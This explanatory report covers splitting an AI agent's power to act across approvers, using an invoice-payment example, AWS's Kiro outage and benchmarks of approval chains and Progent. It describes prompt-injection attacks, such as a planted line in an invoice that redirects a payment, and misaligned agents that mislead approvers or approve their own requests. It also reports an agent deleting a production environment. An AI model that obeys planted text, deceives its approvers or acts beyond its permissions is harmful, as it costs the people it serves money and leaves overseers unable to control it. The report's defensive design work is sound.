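# Splitting the power to act across an AI agent and independent approvers

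## What it means to split the power to act

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools. It can send a payment, delete a file or put new code into service, whereas a chatbot can only write about doing so. Splitting the power to act means building the system around the agent so that it cannot take a consequential action unless one or more approvers agree first. A consequential action is one whose harm would be large or hard to undo, and an approver may be a rule engine, a second AI model or a human.

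The idea is much older than AI. Banks use it for large transfers and the US Air Force uses it for nuclear missiles, and computer scientists wrote it down as a design principle in the 1970s. With an AI agent, the party proposing the action is now software, and often some of the approvers are too.

### An agent that pays invoices

For example, a company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice that arrives by email, finds the matching purchase order and proposes a payment. A policy service, software outside the agent that applies fixed rules, then checks that the supplier is in the company's vendor file, that the bank account matches the one on file, and that the company has not already paid that invoice number. The policy service can refuse or allow the payment, and anything above $10,000 also needs a finance officer's approval. The payment program is the enforcement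 point. It is the only component that can move money, and it carries out a payment only when the required approvals are present.

Suppose a pump supplier bills the company $48,000. The agent responds with a tool call, which *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines as a structured request to run a named function with specific parameters. Here, the function might be "pay supplier", and the parameters would be the supplier's name, the account number, the amount and the invoice number. The model only produces the request, and other software has to execute it, so an approver can intervene after the request is made and before it is executed. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) base their whole analysis on this point in the process in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They argue that a system should decide permission action by action, instead of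 giving the agent broad access at the start and trusting it from then on.

Broad access usually takes the form of a credential, such as a key, password or token, that a system accepts as authority to act. In the example, the agent holds a credential for submitting proposals but none for the bank. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may do this particular thing, for this person, at this time. Credentials tend to blur the two. An agent with a valid token for the company's bank account would pass authentication on every payment it made, including unwanted ones.

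The approval must be designed as carefully as the credential. If the finance officer agreed only to "pay the pump supplier", the agent could change the amount afterwards or use the consent twice. A bound approval prevents this by covering one exact action, once, for a limited time. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that run server clusters, ties each approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the call changes. The human approver sees who asked, the reason, the exact arguments and a dry run of the effect, and unused approvals expire.

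### Asking first and checking afterwards

Two simpler arrangements look much like this one. In the simplest, the company gives the agent the bank credential and instructs it to ask the finance officer before paying more than $10,000. This works the same way as long as the agent asks, but if it fails to ask, nothing stops the payment. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) concluded that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism" after giving three models an instruction of this kind and finding that they let most of the dangerous operations through.

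The military applies the same standard. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), a violation of the two-person rule occurs when a lone individual in a restricted zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not the person touches anything. By that standard, an agent that holds a bank credential and is restrained only by an instruction is in breach before it pays any invoice.

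The other simple arrangement is to let the agent make payments freely and have someone read the log at the end of the week. That may be enough for actions the company can reverse, such as misfiling an invoice, but it is too late for a wire transfer. *Wire Transfers* (2025), a module for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises US banks, describes settlement on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, as "immediate, final, and irrevocable". A single Fedwire payment can be as large as $999,999,999.99. Log review still belongs in the system alongside required approval, because an auditor can notice errors by an approver that the approver is unlikely to notice itself. Jing includes an independent auditor who reviews the ledger on a schedule.

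An approver can make an unsafe approval, which lets a harmful action through, or a false denial, which blocks a legitimate one. The finance officer could avoid all unsafe approvals by refusing every request, but the company would soon lose its suppliers. Any claim that an approver is safe therefore needs to include the rates of both errors.

### Four ways a component goes wrong

The agent may make a mistake. It might misread a decimal point and propose $480,000, or retry a payment that has already gone through. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* ranks runaway loops, in which an agent keeps repeating an action that isn't working, as the most likely harm in practice because they need no adversary. Jing adds that an action can be dangerous even when every input is trustworthy. A filter that screens incoming text for attacks would not catch such an action.

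Those filters are meant to stop outside text from hijacking the agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material a model reads, hoping the model will obey them as if they came from its user. An attacker might add a line to the pump supplier's invoice claiming that the supplier has changed banks, with a new account number and an order to pay it today. Surapani and colleagues explain the attack in terms of borrowed authority. The agent has permission to read the inbox, and strangers can write to that inbox. The planted line has no authority of its own but borrows the user's, so the attacker needs no password. Security researchers have long known the general pattern as the "confused deputy", an intermediary that uses its powers for someone who was never entitled to them.

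An agent may also have misaligned aims, meaning that training has left the model with goals its developers and users did not intend, which it pursues without any outsider's help. For example, an agent that cared about emptying the invoice queue, whatever the company wanted, might describe doubtful invoices in the words most likely to satisfy the finance officer. This is harder to guard against than carelessness, because a misaligned agent can look for the weakest approver instead of erring at random. Jing plans for it by assuming that the agent itself is the adversary, fully controls everything it emits, and is "goal-directed rather than merely careless".

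In a technical compromise, the attacker bypasses the model's judgment by stealing a credential, tampering with a software library or altering a configuration file.

All four can strike an approver as well, though they look different there.

| Failure | In the policy service | In the finance officer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A rule compares two amounts and ignores the currency | The officer reads $48,000 as $4,800 |
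| Hijacking by outside text | Fixed rules do not follow prose, but a forged letter may put a false account number into the vendor file they consult | The officer believes an email that seems to come from the chief executive |
| Misaligned aims | It has no aims, but whoever writes the rules may leave a gap on purpose | The officer takes a share of a fraudulent payment |
| Technical compromise | An intruder edits the rules | An intruder steals the officer's password and approves in the officer's name |

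A second AI model acting as approver is vulnerable to all four in much the same way as the agent, including prompt injection, since it may have to read the same invoice.

*Before the Tool Call* treats the gap between what agents can do and what they should do as an authorization problem, not an alignment problem. That seems right for the enforcement point. The payment program blocks any payment that lacks its approvals, whether the attempt came from a mistake, a hijacking or a bad goal. The view is less convincing for the approvers, who have to judge whether the payment is a good one, partly from material the agent has prepared. For that judgment, it matters a great deal whether the agent is confused or trying to deceive them.

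### The missile crew and the bank clerk

The best-known version of the split is the launch procedure for the US Minuteman missile. The National Park Service's *Missileers* describes the procedure used at Ellsworth Air Force Base. The two officers on duty each put a personal padlock on the metal box that held the launch keys. When an order came, both had to agree that it was authentic. They then unlocked the box and turned their keys at the same moment, in two switches too far apart for one person to turn both. This counted as one vote, and a launch required another from a different launch center.

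This second layer is a k-of-n rule, under which an action runs when at least k of n approvers agree. Here k is two and n is the number of launch centers. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force feature on the current Minuteman III, reports that the designers also worried about false denials, so several centers together can override one that tries to block an authorized launch. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) also require a "one-vote timer" of at least 30 minutes, to give other centers time to notice a single launch command and inhibit it. Colleagues who are watching and can veto a launch therefore add to the protection that the second key provides.

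Banks call their version maker-checker. One employee enters a payment and a different one confirms it. In a 2009 letter, *Two Tier checking in RTGS Transactions*, the Reserve Bank of India reminded banks that this was mandatory in the country's system for large payments. Later regulations absorbed the letter's instructions. FDIC examiners look for a three-way split, in which different people grant access rights, originate payments and approve them. They also test that administrators cannot send money themselves, because an employee who can create users could create a checker to approve their own payments.

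The usual reference in computing is *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that lists "separation of privilege" among eight design principles. They wrote that, where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one, an observation they credited to Roger Needham. Once the mechanism is locked, different programs, organizations or individuals can hold the keys, and no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. These three causes correspond fairly well to the invoice agent's mistakes, hijackings and bad aims.

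David Clark and David Wilson brought the accountants' practice into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military systems mostly protect secrets, whereas a business mostly needs to keep its books correct, even against employees who are entitled to use them. Their model lets users change important data only through certified procedures, called well-formed transactions. It also requires separation of duties, which divides each operation among different people so that no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive action. In their example of a purchase, one person authorizes the order, another records that the goods came, another records the invoice, and another authorizes payment, so a thief needs accomplices. Clark and Wilson applied the same rule to the procedures, so whoever certifies one may not run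 it.

### What the older designs took for granted

All of these schemes relied on facts about people that their designers seldom had to state. The most obvious is that people have separate bodies. Placing two switches far apart is a safeguard only because one person can't reach both at once. This protection can fail when a token stands in for the body. The Reserve Bank of India, for example, had come across frauds in which one official used smart cards meant for different officials, so the system counted one person as two. Software has no separate body for a credential to represent. An enforcement point can't distinguish one process with two credentials from two parties, and Jing cites an industry analysis warning that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through one another.

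People also have separate interests. Clark and Wilson's scheme is strong because a colleague asked to collude may refuse and report the attempt. Two copies of one AI model share their training and whatever aims it gave them, so one may not need to persuade the other to collude. They also share weaknesses. *Schneider on Security* notes that computers running replicas of a service in different places tend to break down independently, but an attack that works on one replica will probably work on the others. Likewise, a prompt injection that fools the agent could fool an approver built on the same model.

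Human approvers can also be held personally liable. Military personnel who ignore the two-person rule violate Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The U.S. Air Force also screens them beforehand. Each member must hold a reliability certification, know the task and be able to detect a wrong act promptly, and two people with only interim certification may not form a team. A policy service can't be held personally liable, so liability passes to the company that installed it, or to the finance officer at the end of the chain, who may have seen very little of the earlier steps.

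Software controls have some advantages over two people with physical keys. A rule engine applies the same test to every invoice and cannot be bribed. A bound approval fixes the exact sum and account, which a physical key cannot do. But these advantages do not replace independence, and a designer who copies the two keys without the two people may have left out the more important safeguard.

### Three conditions

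The split protects the company only if the agent has no other way to produce the same effect. If the agent can also log in to the bank's website, it can bypass the policy service and the finance officer. Saltzer and Schroeder called the corresponding principle complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority.

The approvers must also fail independently. The policy service and the finance officer both check the account number against the vendor file. This file is their evidence source, the record an approver uses to check an action. If it is their only one, a single false entry misleads them both. The file is then a shared dependency, something several approvers rely on and whose failure makes them fail together. Approvers also lose their independence through collusion, when one knowingly helps the agent or another approver pass an action it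 should refuse.

Finally, each approver must check the action before approving it. The U.S. Air Force allows one missile officer to sleep on duty, but it requires both to be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act whenever the container with the launch authenticators is unlocked. If a finance officer approves the pump supplier's payment without opening the invoice, and the policy service has also missed the error, the agent alone has in effect decided to pay the $48,000.

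## Keeping the agent from acting alone

The pump supplier's $48,000 invoice exceeds the $10,000 limit, so its payment must go through every step between the agent's proposal and the company's records.

### From proposal to log entry

The agent starts by writing a request in a fixed format. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes one such format. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to an internet standards body, and it comes from one company, EMILIA Protocol, and expires in January 2027. Each request names the type of action, the system and record it would change, the parameters, the agent proposing it, the policy that applies and the time. Fixed fields let the policy service compare one account number with another. Jing also uses typed requests, so that the gate doesn't have to work out what a line of command text would do. In *Sovereign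 Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud infrastructure, these requests are "unprivileged", meaning they carry no authority.

The policy service then returns one of three verdicts: allow, refuse or ask a human. In this case, the verdict is to ask a human.

Next, software puts the request into a standard form and computes its fingerprint, or digest. Schrock uses the standard form so that the same payment gives the same digest however the software orders its fields. The finance officer reads the amount and account, then signs the digest with a key that only the officer holds. The signature also covers a unique random number and an expiry time. In Schrock's worked example, a $2.4 million wire transfer, the approver has 15 minutes.

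The payment program now checks everything again, because conditions may have changed since the officer signed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of a vendor that the company blocks after someone has approved its invoice. The signature is genuine and the amount is unchanged, but the payment is now wrong. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) calls for this check immediately before the action takes effect, because a genuine approval can be out of date. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, the component that executes actions checks whether the approval has expired or been revoked, and whether the live system has drifted from the state the approval was based on.

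If the checks pass, the program marks the approval as used before it sends the payment. If it sent the money first and crashed before marking the approval, a restarted copy would find an unused approval and pay again. Zhang and colleagues instead accept the risk that a crash between the two steps can use up an approval without sending the payment, which somebody then has to approve again. If the bank accepts the payment but its reply gets lost, their prototype, EffectMatch, records the outcome as indeterminate and blocks both automatic retries and any later work that relies on the payment.

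The last step is the log entry. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* separates four facts that a carelessly designed log might merge: the action was eligible to run, it ran, someone observed the outcome, and the outcome was acceptable. Logs can also lose entries without anyone noticing. When Jing had two processes write to the same ledger at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight processes, 31.32% did. Making the processes take turns stopped the losses, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

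### Who holds the bank credential

The agent never holds the bank credential. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a companion to *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, warns that an agent with a standing credential, one that works at any time without further permission, could skip the approval step. The signed approval would then only be a record for auditors to read afterwards. The paper proposes a broker that alone holds the credential. In its example, an agent wants a firewall port opened. Once the checks pass, the broker creates a short-lived token valid only for that operation on that target, and makes the change itself.

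The design assumes that the cloud provider rejects changes from anyone except the broker, which may be harder to arrange than moving a password. A company could take the bank login away from the agent but still let the agent upload a payment file that the bank collects overnight. Or, if the agent can edit the vendor file, it could change the pump supplier's account number, and the company might then approve a payment to the wrong account.

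Zhang and colleagues address this problem with a test that each operation must pass before it runs. EffectMatch classifies every route by which the process could make a lasting change or send something out. Each route must be either observed or blocked, and a single unclassified route stops the operation. One route that is easy to miss is a database trigger, a rule that automatically makes a second change whenever a certain first change happens. Because of a trigger, an agent approved to mark an invoice as paid might also send out a notification that nobody approved.

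The researchers tested this on three public database tasks. A rule checker that inspected the agent's commands rejected all nine unapproved changes that were visible in the command text, but accepted all 27 runs in which the command was unchanged and a database trigger altered the result. EffectMatch rejected all 27 after running each command reversibly and comparing the actual changes with the approved ones. The researchers planted these faults themselves in a database they had configured for the purpose, so the perfect score is little evidence of how often such faults occur or how many would be hidden in a less orderly system. The method also can't undo a wire transfer. For outside services that can't hold a change for inspection, the stronger of the researchers' two arrangements again requires that only the enforcement point has a working credential.

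Schrock grades systems by where the check happens. In the strongest grade, the system that finally carries out the action verifies the approval itself. In the middle grade, a layer between the agent and the credential does the checking. This protects well against a mistaken or hijacked agent, but someone who controls the layer's code can bypass the check. In the weakest grade, nothing blocks the action, and approvals serve only as evidence. The company with the pump invoice has a middle-grade system. Its bank accepts whatever the payment program sends, so anyone who can edit that program can pay without the finance officer's approval.

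*Agent Authenticator* (2026) instead gives the agent its own credential. A human signs a mandate that lists which services the agent may use, what it may do there, which actions need fresh human approval and when the mandate ends. Each time the agent uses its credential, it signs a statement containing the action and a digest of the mandate. If the action needed fresh approval, the statement also carries the human's signature. This could suit purchases from outside shops, where the company has no payment program of its own between the agent and the shop. But it relies on every shop to enforce the mandate, and a shop that ignores the mandate offers no protection.

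### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, an AI agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was working with an engineer's permissions when a customer-facing system went down. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change the system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. Such changes normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it in this case.

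Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event was extremely limited and affected only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. The company told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

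Under any of these accounts, the agent could do anything the engineer's role allowed, and that role allowed too much. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same outage. That is probably true, and it is a good reason to put the control on the credential, where it applies to both people and agents. Requesting authorization by default is a weaker control, because users configure which actions Kiro may take, and the engineer who started the work may also be the one who answers the request.

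Amazon later required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder found this hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. That criticism seems a little unfair, since peer review is meant to catch one person's errors, but the new rule does suggest that a second approval had been missing. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

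Amazon's retail business also had a series of outages a few months later. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) cited a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. Fortune (2026) cited a CNBC report that the reference to AI had been removed from the internal document before the meeting it was written for.

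### What a bound approval needs

Without the credential, the agent must ask for approval before it can act, and a bound approval permits only the action it asked for. The pump invoice example shows what each of the approval's four properties prevents.

| Property | How it works | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the exact action | The officer's signature covers the amount, account and invoice number | The agent changes the account number after the officer signs |
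| Single use | The payment program marks the approval as spent | A retry pays the $48,000 twice |
| Expiry | The approval lapses after a set time | The agent uses an approval from March in June, when the company is disputing the invoice |
| Silence counts as refusal | An unanswered request lapses | The agent asks at midnight and pays because nobody objected |

The digest has to cover what runs. Jing's first version checked a digest of the agent's stated intent but not of the file that would carry it out, so an attacker could get approval for a harmless file and then replace its contents. In an end-to-end test, two of seven such alterations deleted a decoy file. After Jing added a check of the file, none of the seven ran. A payment system could have the same flaw if the officer signed "the pump supplier's invoice" and the program looked up the account number later.

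Agents that use a web browser have a similar weakness. A malicious page can show the right recipient while the human reads it, then substitute another when the agent submits the form. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) handles this by recording the approved recipient and amount and comparing them with the request as it leaves the browser. If anything differs, the action stops and the details go back to the human.

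One version of Jing's design left approvals valid after use and blocked only 77.8% of attempts to replay them. Making approvals single-use raised that to 100%. The flaw didn't show up in the overall results because a reused approval looked like another passing case, and Jing found it only by trying to use an approval twice. In the corrected design, the component that executes the action also records that the approval has been used, so a later record-keeping failure can't leave it valid.

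Expiry limits how old an approval can get, but the company could still block a vendor two minutes after the officer signs. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tie each approval to the state of the task, so a change in that state invalidates the approval.

Treating silence as refusal causes false denials. In Jing's design, an unanswered request becomes a denial after a fixed time, and the ledger entry names no one as having denied it. If the finance officer is on holiday, the pump supplier goes unpaid until someone with the same authority steps in. Schrock makes expired and refused requests permanently unusable. But each new attempt gets a new random number, so an agent could ask again for the same payment unless the policy service also limits repeated requests.

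### The European payment rule and the receipt draft

European banks already have to use something close to a bound approval when their customers pay online. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires this because remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud. Under its chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, customers prove their identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. This produces an authentication code that the bank may accept only once. For a remote payment, the code must also be specific to the amount and the payee, and the bank must make the customer aware of both. Changing either one invalidates the code. The regulation calls this dynamic linking.

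Schrock's draft applies the same idea to any action. Checking the amount and payee can catch most problems with a single payment, but deleting a database involves neither. The draft's digest covers the whole request, and the approver's signature also covers the exact version of the policy that required the approval.

The difference also matters when a customer approves several payments at once. The European code for a batch must match the total amount and the list of payees, but the wording does not require it to fix each payee's share. An agent paying 40 suppliers could therefore move money from one to another without changing anything the code has to cover, but doing so would change a digest of the full payment list.

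Schrock requires every approval to have an expiry time. The European articles on the code set no expiry time for the code itself, though they limit a logged-in customer to five minutes of inactivity. The European rule is meant to confirm that the payer agreed to the payment, so the same person can propose and approve it. Schrock forbids the proposer from approving, since the proposer is usually an agent.

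The draft is voluntary, however, whereas banks must follow the regulation. Schrock openly acknowledges that much remains unfinished. Formal models, which are mathematical descriptions that software can check exhaustively, show that the protocol's logic rules out replay and self-approval, but not that any particular installation is impossible to bypass. The reference software also lacks three mechanisms the draft requires, including the label that tells others which grade of enforcement a system uses.

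A proposed EU payments regulation may settle when a customer must authenticate an agent's purchase. Merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), which the seller triggers under an earlier agreement, can go through without authentication. Berryman argues in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (2026) that a purchase the customer asked the agent to make does not qualify, because the customer triggered the payment. A payment under a standing mandate given directly to the seller could still qualify. The Council of the EU adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026), but in early November Parliament had yet to vote and the text was not law.

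### How much the pieces stop

Jing's September 2026 experiment tested how these controls perform when someone tries to get around them. The benchmark has 313 cases. There are 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, and 122 forbidden operations disguised so that a rule may fail to recognize them. Another 31 cases tamper with approvals or reuse them, and 32 deliberately break part of the system, for example by removing the policy file. Jing ran the cases on eight variants of the system, from direct execution with no controls to the full design.

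The main results come from the 117 disguised operations that could actually run.

| Variant | Disguised harmful actions let through | Ordinary tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rule gate that reads the command | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full approval chain | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full approval chain plus operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on which files a process can change. The gate checks a command's text, so a well-disguised harmful command can get through. The sandbox blocks forbidden changes however the command is written. Jing warns against crediting the approval design with the final figure, because the last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came entirely from the sandbox. A company that copied the approval chain without the sandbox should expect a figure closer to 30.8%.

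The sandbox also caused all the false denials. It blocked six of the 54 ordinary tasks because it did not allow work in some folders that the gate allowed. Better configuration might prevent most of these denials. With so few tasks, the true false-denial rate could be from about 5% to 22%.

When the system checked a file's bytes just before running it, it blocked 90.3% of altered or misused approvals, up from 61.3% without the check. The check made no difference to the disguised operations, because their contents never changed after approval. The system refused to act in 87.5% of the cases where Jing deliberately broke parts of it, so it did not always fail safely.

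For comparison, Jing gave 59 of the disguised cases to three language models that had only been told to seek approval. Claude Opus 5 let 89.8% through, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. When given the same case five times, each model gave the same answer every time in only about 50% to 70% of cases.

In calculating these percentages, Jing treated every request for approval as if the agent had granted it itself, so a model that stopped to ask scored no better than one that went ahead. Jing applied the same convention to the gate. This is reasonable for an agent running unattended, but it means nobody measured what a human approver would have caught. The 30.8% might be much lower if an attentive finance officer reviewed the requests.

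The experiment has other limits. Jing alone designed the system, wrote the benchmark and ran it on a single Windows machine, but froze the benchmark before testing any version. The language models were tested on a smaller sample than the gate was. The 7.7% also comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing reran some of the attacks on the real sandbox, five of the 66 that could be evaluated (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, because the model had predicted none of those five. Three deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, but one deleted a file outside it, on another disk, without any warning.

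A paired test gives better evidence that the sandbox works. Jing ran each of 88 attacks with the sandbox on and with it off, and 45 attacks that the sandbox had blocked went through when it was off. During an early attempt with the sandbox off, two attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

Jing did not test collusion, and assumed that the agent could not alter the gate, the policy file or the ledger.

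## Rules that decide which actions need whose approval

The finance officer sees the pump supplier's $48,000 invoice only because a rule sends payments above $10,000 to a human. If the limit were $100,000, the agent could get the invoice paid without the officer's approval, even though the agent has no bank credential and the payment program makes every check correctly.

### How a policy service reaches an answer

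The policy service works from the agent's structured request. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) divides the request into the principal (who is asking), the action (what they want to do), the resource (what they want to do it to) and the context (the circumstances). For the pump invoice, the principal is the invoice agent, the action is "pay supplier" and the resource is the company's bank account. The context includes the amount, the payee's account number and the time.

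AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that each rule in Cedar, the company's open-source rule language, combines an effect, a scope and a condition. One of AWS's example rules permits (the effect) refunds through a particular gateway (the scope) if the user is "refund-agent" and the amount is below $500 (the condition). Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. A policy service with no rules therefore refuses everything, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* points out.

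The invoice company's rules might look like this in pseudocode. The policy service reads them from the top and stops at the first one that applies.

```
limit = $10,000

Rule 1: if payee_account != vendor_file[supplier].account   -> REFUSE
Rule 2: if invoice_number is in paid_invoices               -> REFUSE
Rule 3: if amount > limit                                   -> ASK finance_officer
Rule 4: if invoice matches an open purchase order           -> ALLOW
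Otherwise                                                   -> REFUSE
```

The pump supplier's account matches the vendor file and its invoice number is new, so rules 1 and 2 don't apply. The amount is above the limit, so rule 3 sends the payment to the finance officer. If a cleaning company bills $2,300 against an open purchase order, rules 1 to 3 don't apply, and rule 4 allows the payment without human approval. A planted account number in the cleaning invoice would trigger rule 1.

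A $2,300 invoice with no purchase order matches no earlier rule, so the last line applies and the policy service refuses it. *AESP* (2026), a design for payments by AI agents, sends unmatched actions to a human instead. This avoids some false denials, but every gap in the rules adds to the reviewer's workload.

Cedar can only permit or deny a request. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) considers this too limited for agents and proposes six further responses, including escalating to a human and narrowing what the agent may do. Raghav and colleagues attach obligations to the decision, such as obtaining human approval. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a simpler solution. Its example rule permits a share sale only if someone approved the same sale within the previous hour, and otherwise the sale is denied.

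### Sorting actions by risk

A dollar limit only works for payments. For an agent's other actions, a company can set rules based on whether it can undo them, how much they could cost and where they take effect. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone. It carries out medium-risk actions too, but an operator gets a notification. High-risk or irreversible actions need a human's approval first.

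AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* is stricter. Its baseline requires one reviewer even for low-risk changes to data, and tighter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. A company that applied this to every $2,300 cleaning bill would soon have a tired finance officer. The invoice company might settle on something like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Possible cost | Destination | Approval beyond the policy service |
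|---|---|---|---|---|
| File an invoice | Yes | Negligible | Internal folder | None |
| Pay a regular supplier | No | $2,300 | Account on file | None |
| Pay a new supplier for the first time | No | $2,300 | Account never used before | Finance officer |
| Pay the pump supplier | No | $48,000 | Account on file | Finance officer |
| Change a supplier's account number | Yes, until the next payment | Every later payment | Vendor file | Finance officer, after phoning the supplier |

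The last row shows why reversibility can mislead. The company can correct a wrong account number in seconds, but it can't recall a wire transfer that went out in the meantime.

No table covers every action, but AWS warns against relying on an AI model to sort them if it reads the same untrusted content as the request. Hostile text in that content could cause the model to label the request low-risk. For example, a line in the invoice calling the payment a routine correction might keep the finance officer from seeing it, so an attacker wouldn't need to deceive the officer. AWS does allow a model to suggest a label if fixed rules recheck it. A cautious company could let the model raise an action's risk tier but never lower it.

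Fixed rules are also fast. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into fixed checks, and reports that each check takes microseconds. In its tests on simulated airline customer service, a model that reviewed each change to a booking or account added 74% to the running time.

### Progent

Handwritten rules suit an agent that only pays invoices, but a general office assistant may need different permissions every few minutes, and nobody can write rules for each task in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each task and ordinary software to enforce them.

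Suppose a user asks the assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes rules that also allow reading email and posting to Slack. Once the assistant finds the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the assistant tries to follow it. No rule allows sending email, so the software blocks the attempt and returns an error message, and the assistant carries on with the summary.

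The planted text might also persuade the rule-writing model to allow sending email. Progent guards against this by requiring approval for any expansion of the agent's permissions. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ are a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that they allow nothing the old rules blocked. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical statements of this kind, searches for a tool call that P′ allows and P blocks. If there is none, the new rules take effect immediately. Otherwise, they need approval.

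The researchers tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in material an agent reads during banking, travel and office tasks. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules reduced the attack success rate on ASB to zero.

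These results are weak evidence about approvers, because the software approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. On AgentDojo, the initial rules alone had already cut the attack rate to 2.5%. The rate fell to 0% with a human reviewing the initial rules and each expansion, but the researchers assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would reject any malicious address. Only 6% of rule updates were expansions, so a real reviewer would have had few expansions to read.

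Later tests by other groups found a much larger loss of usefulness. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used 60 tasks that an agent can't fully plan in advance, such as a purchase where the shop emails a one-time code halfway through. By the paper's count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reran part of AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and rule writer.

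| Test | Agent model | Successful attacks, without → with Progent | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| Part of AgentDojo, Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1% (under attack) |
| AgentDyn, Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% |
| AgentDyn, Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 25.0% |
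| AgentDyn, Li and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11.9% → 0% | 60.0% → 13.3% |

Li and colleagues blame the larger number of tools in their tasks. The rule writer often misjudged which ones the agent would need, and its errors accumulated until the rules blocked almost everything useful. The low attack rates on AgentDyn are therefore less impressive, because an agent blocked from most actions has few ways to do harm. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a competing system, found a milder trade-off. In its tests, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks, but usefulness fell to 69.2%.

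Narisetty and colleagues also found that Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. An attack they designed to target the rule writer succeeded in 2.6% of cases, less often than the standard attack, but they caution that it may have been weak. The models in all these tests are now old, and the standard attack mostly fails against newer ones even without a defense. On AgentDyn, it succeeded against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 0.9% of cases, which leaves Progent little to improve.

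### Ways around a rule

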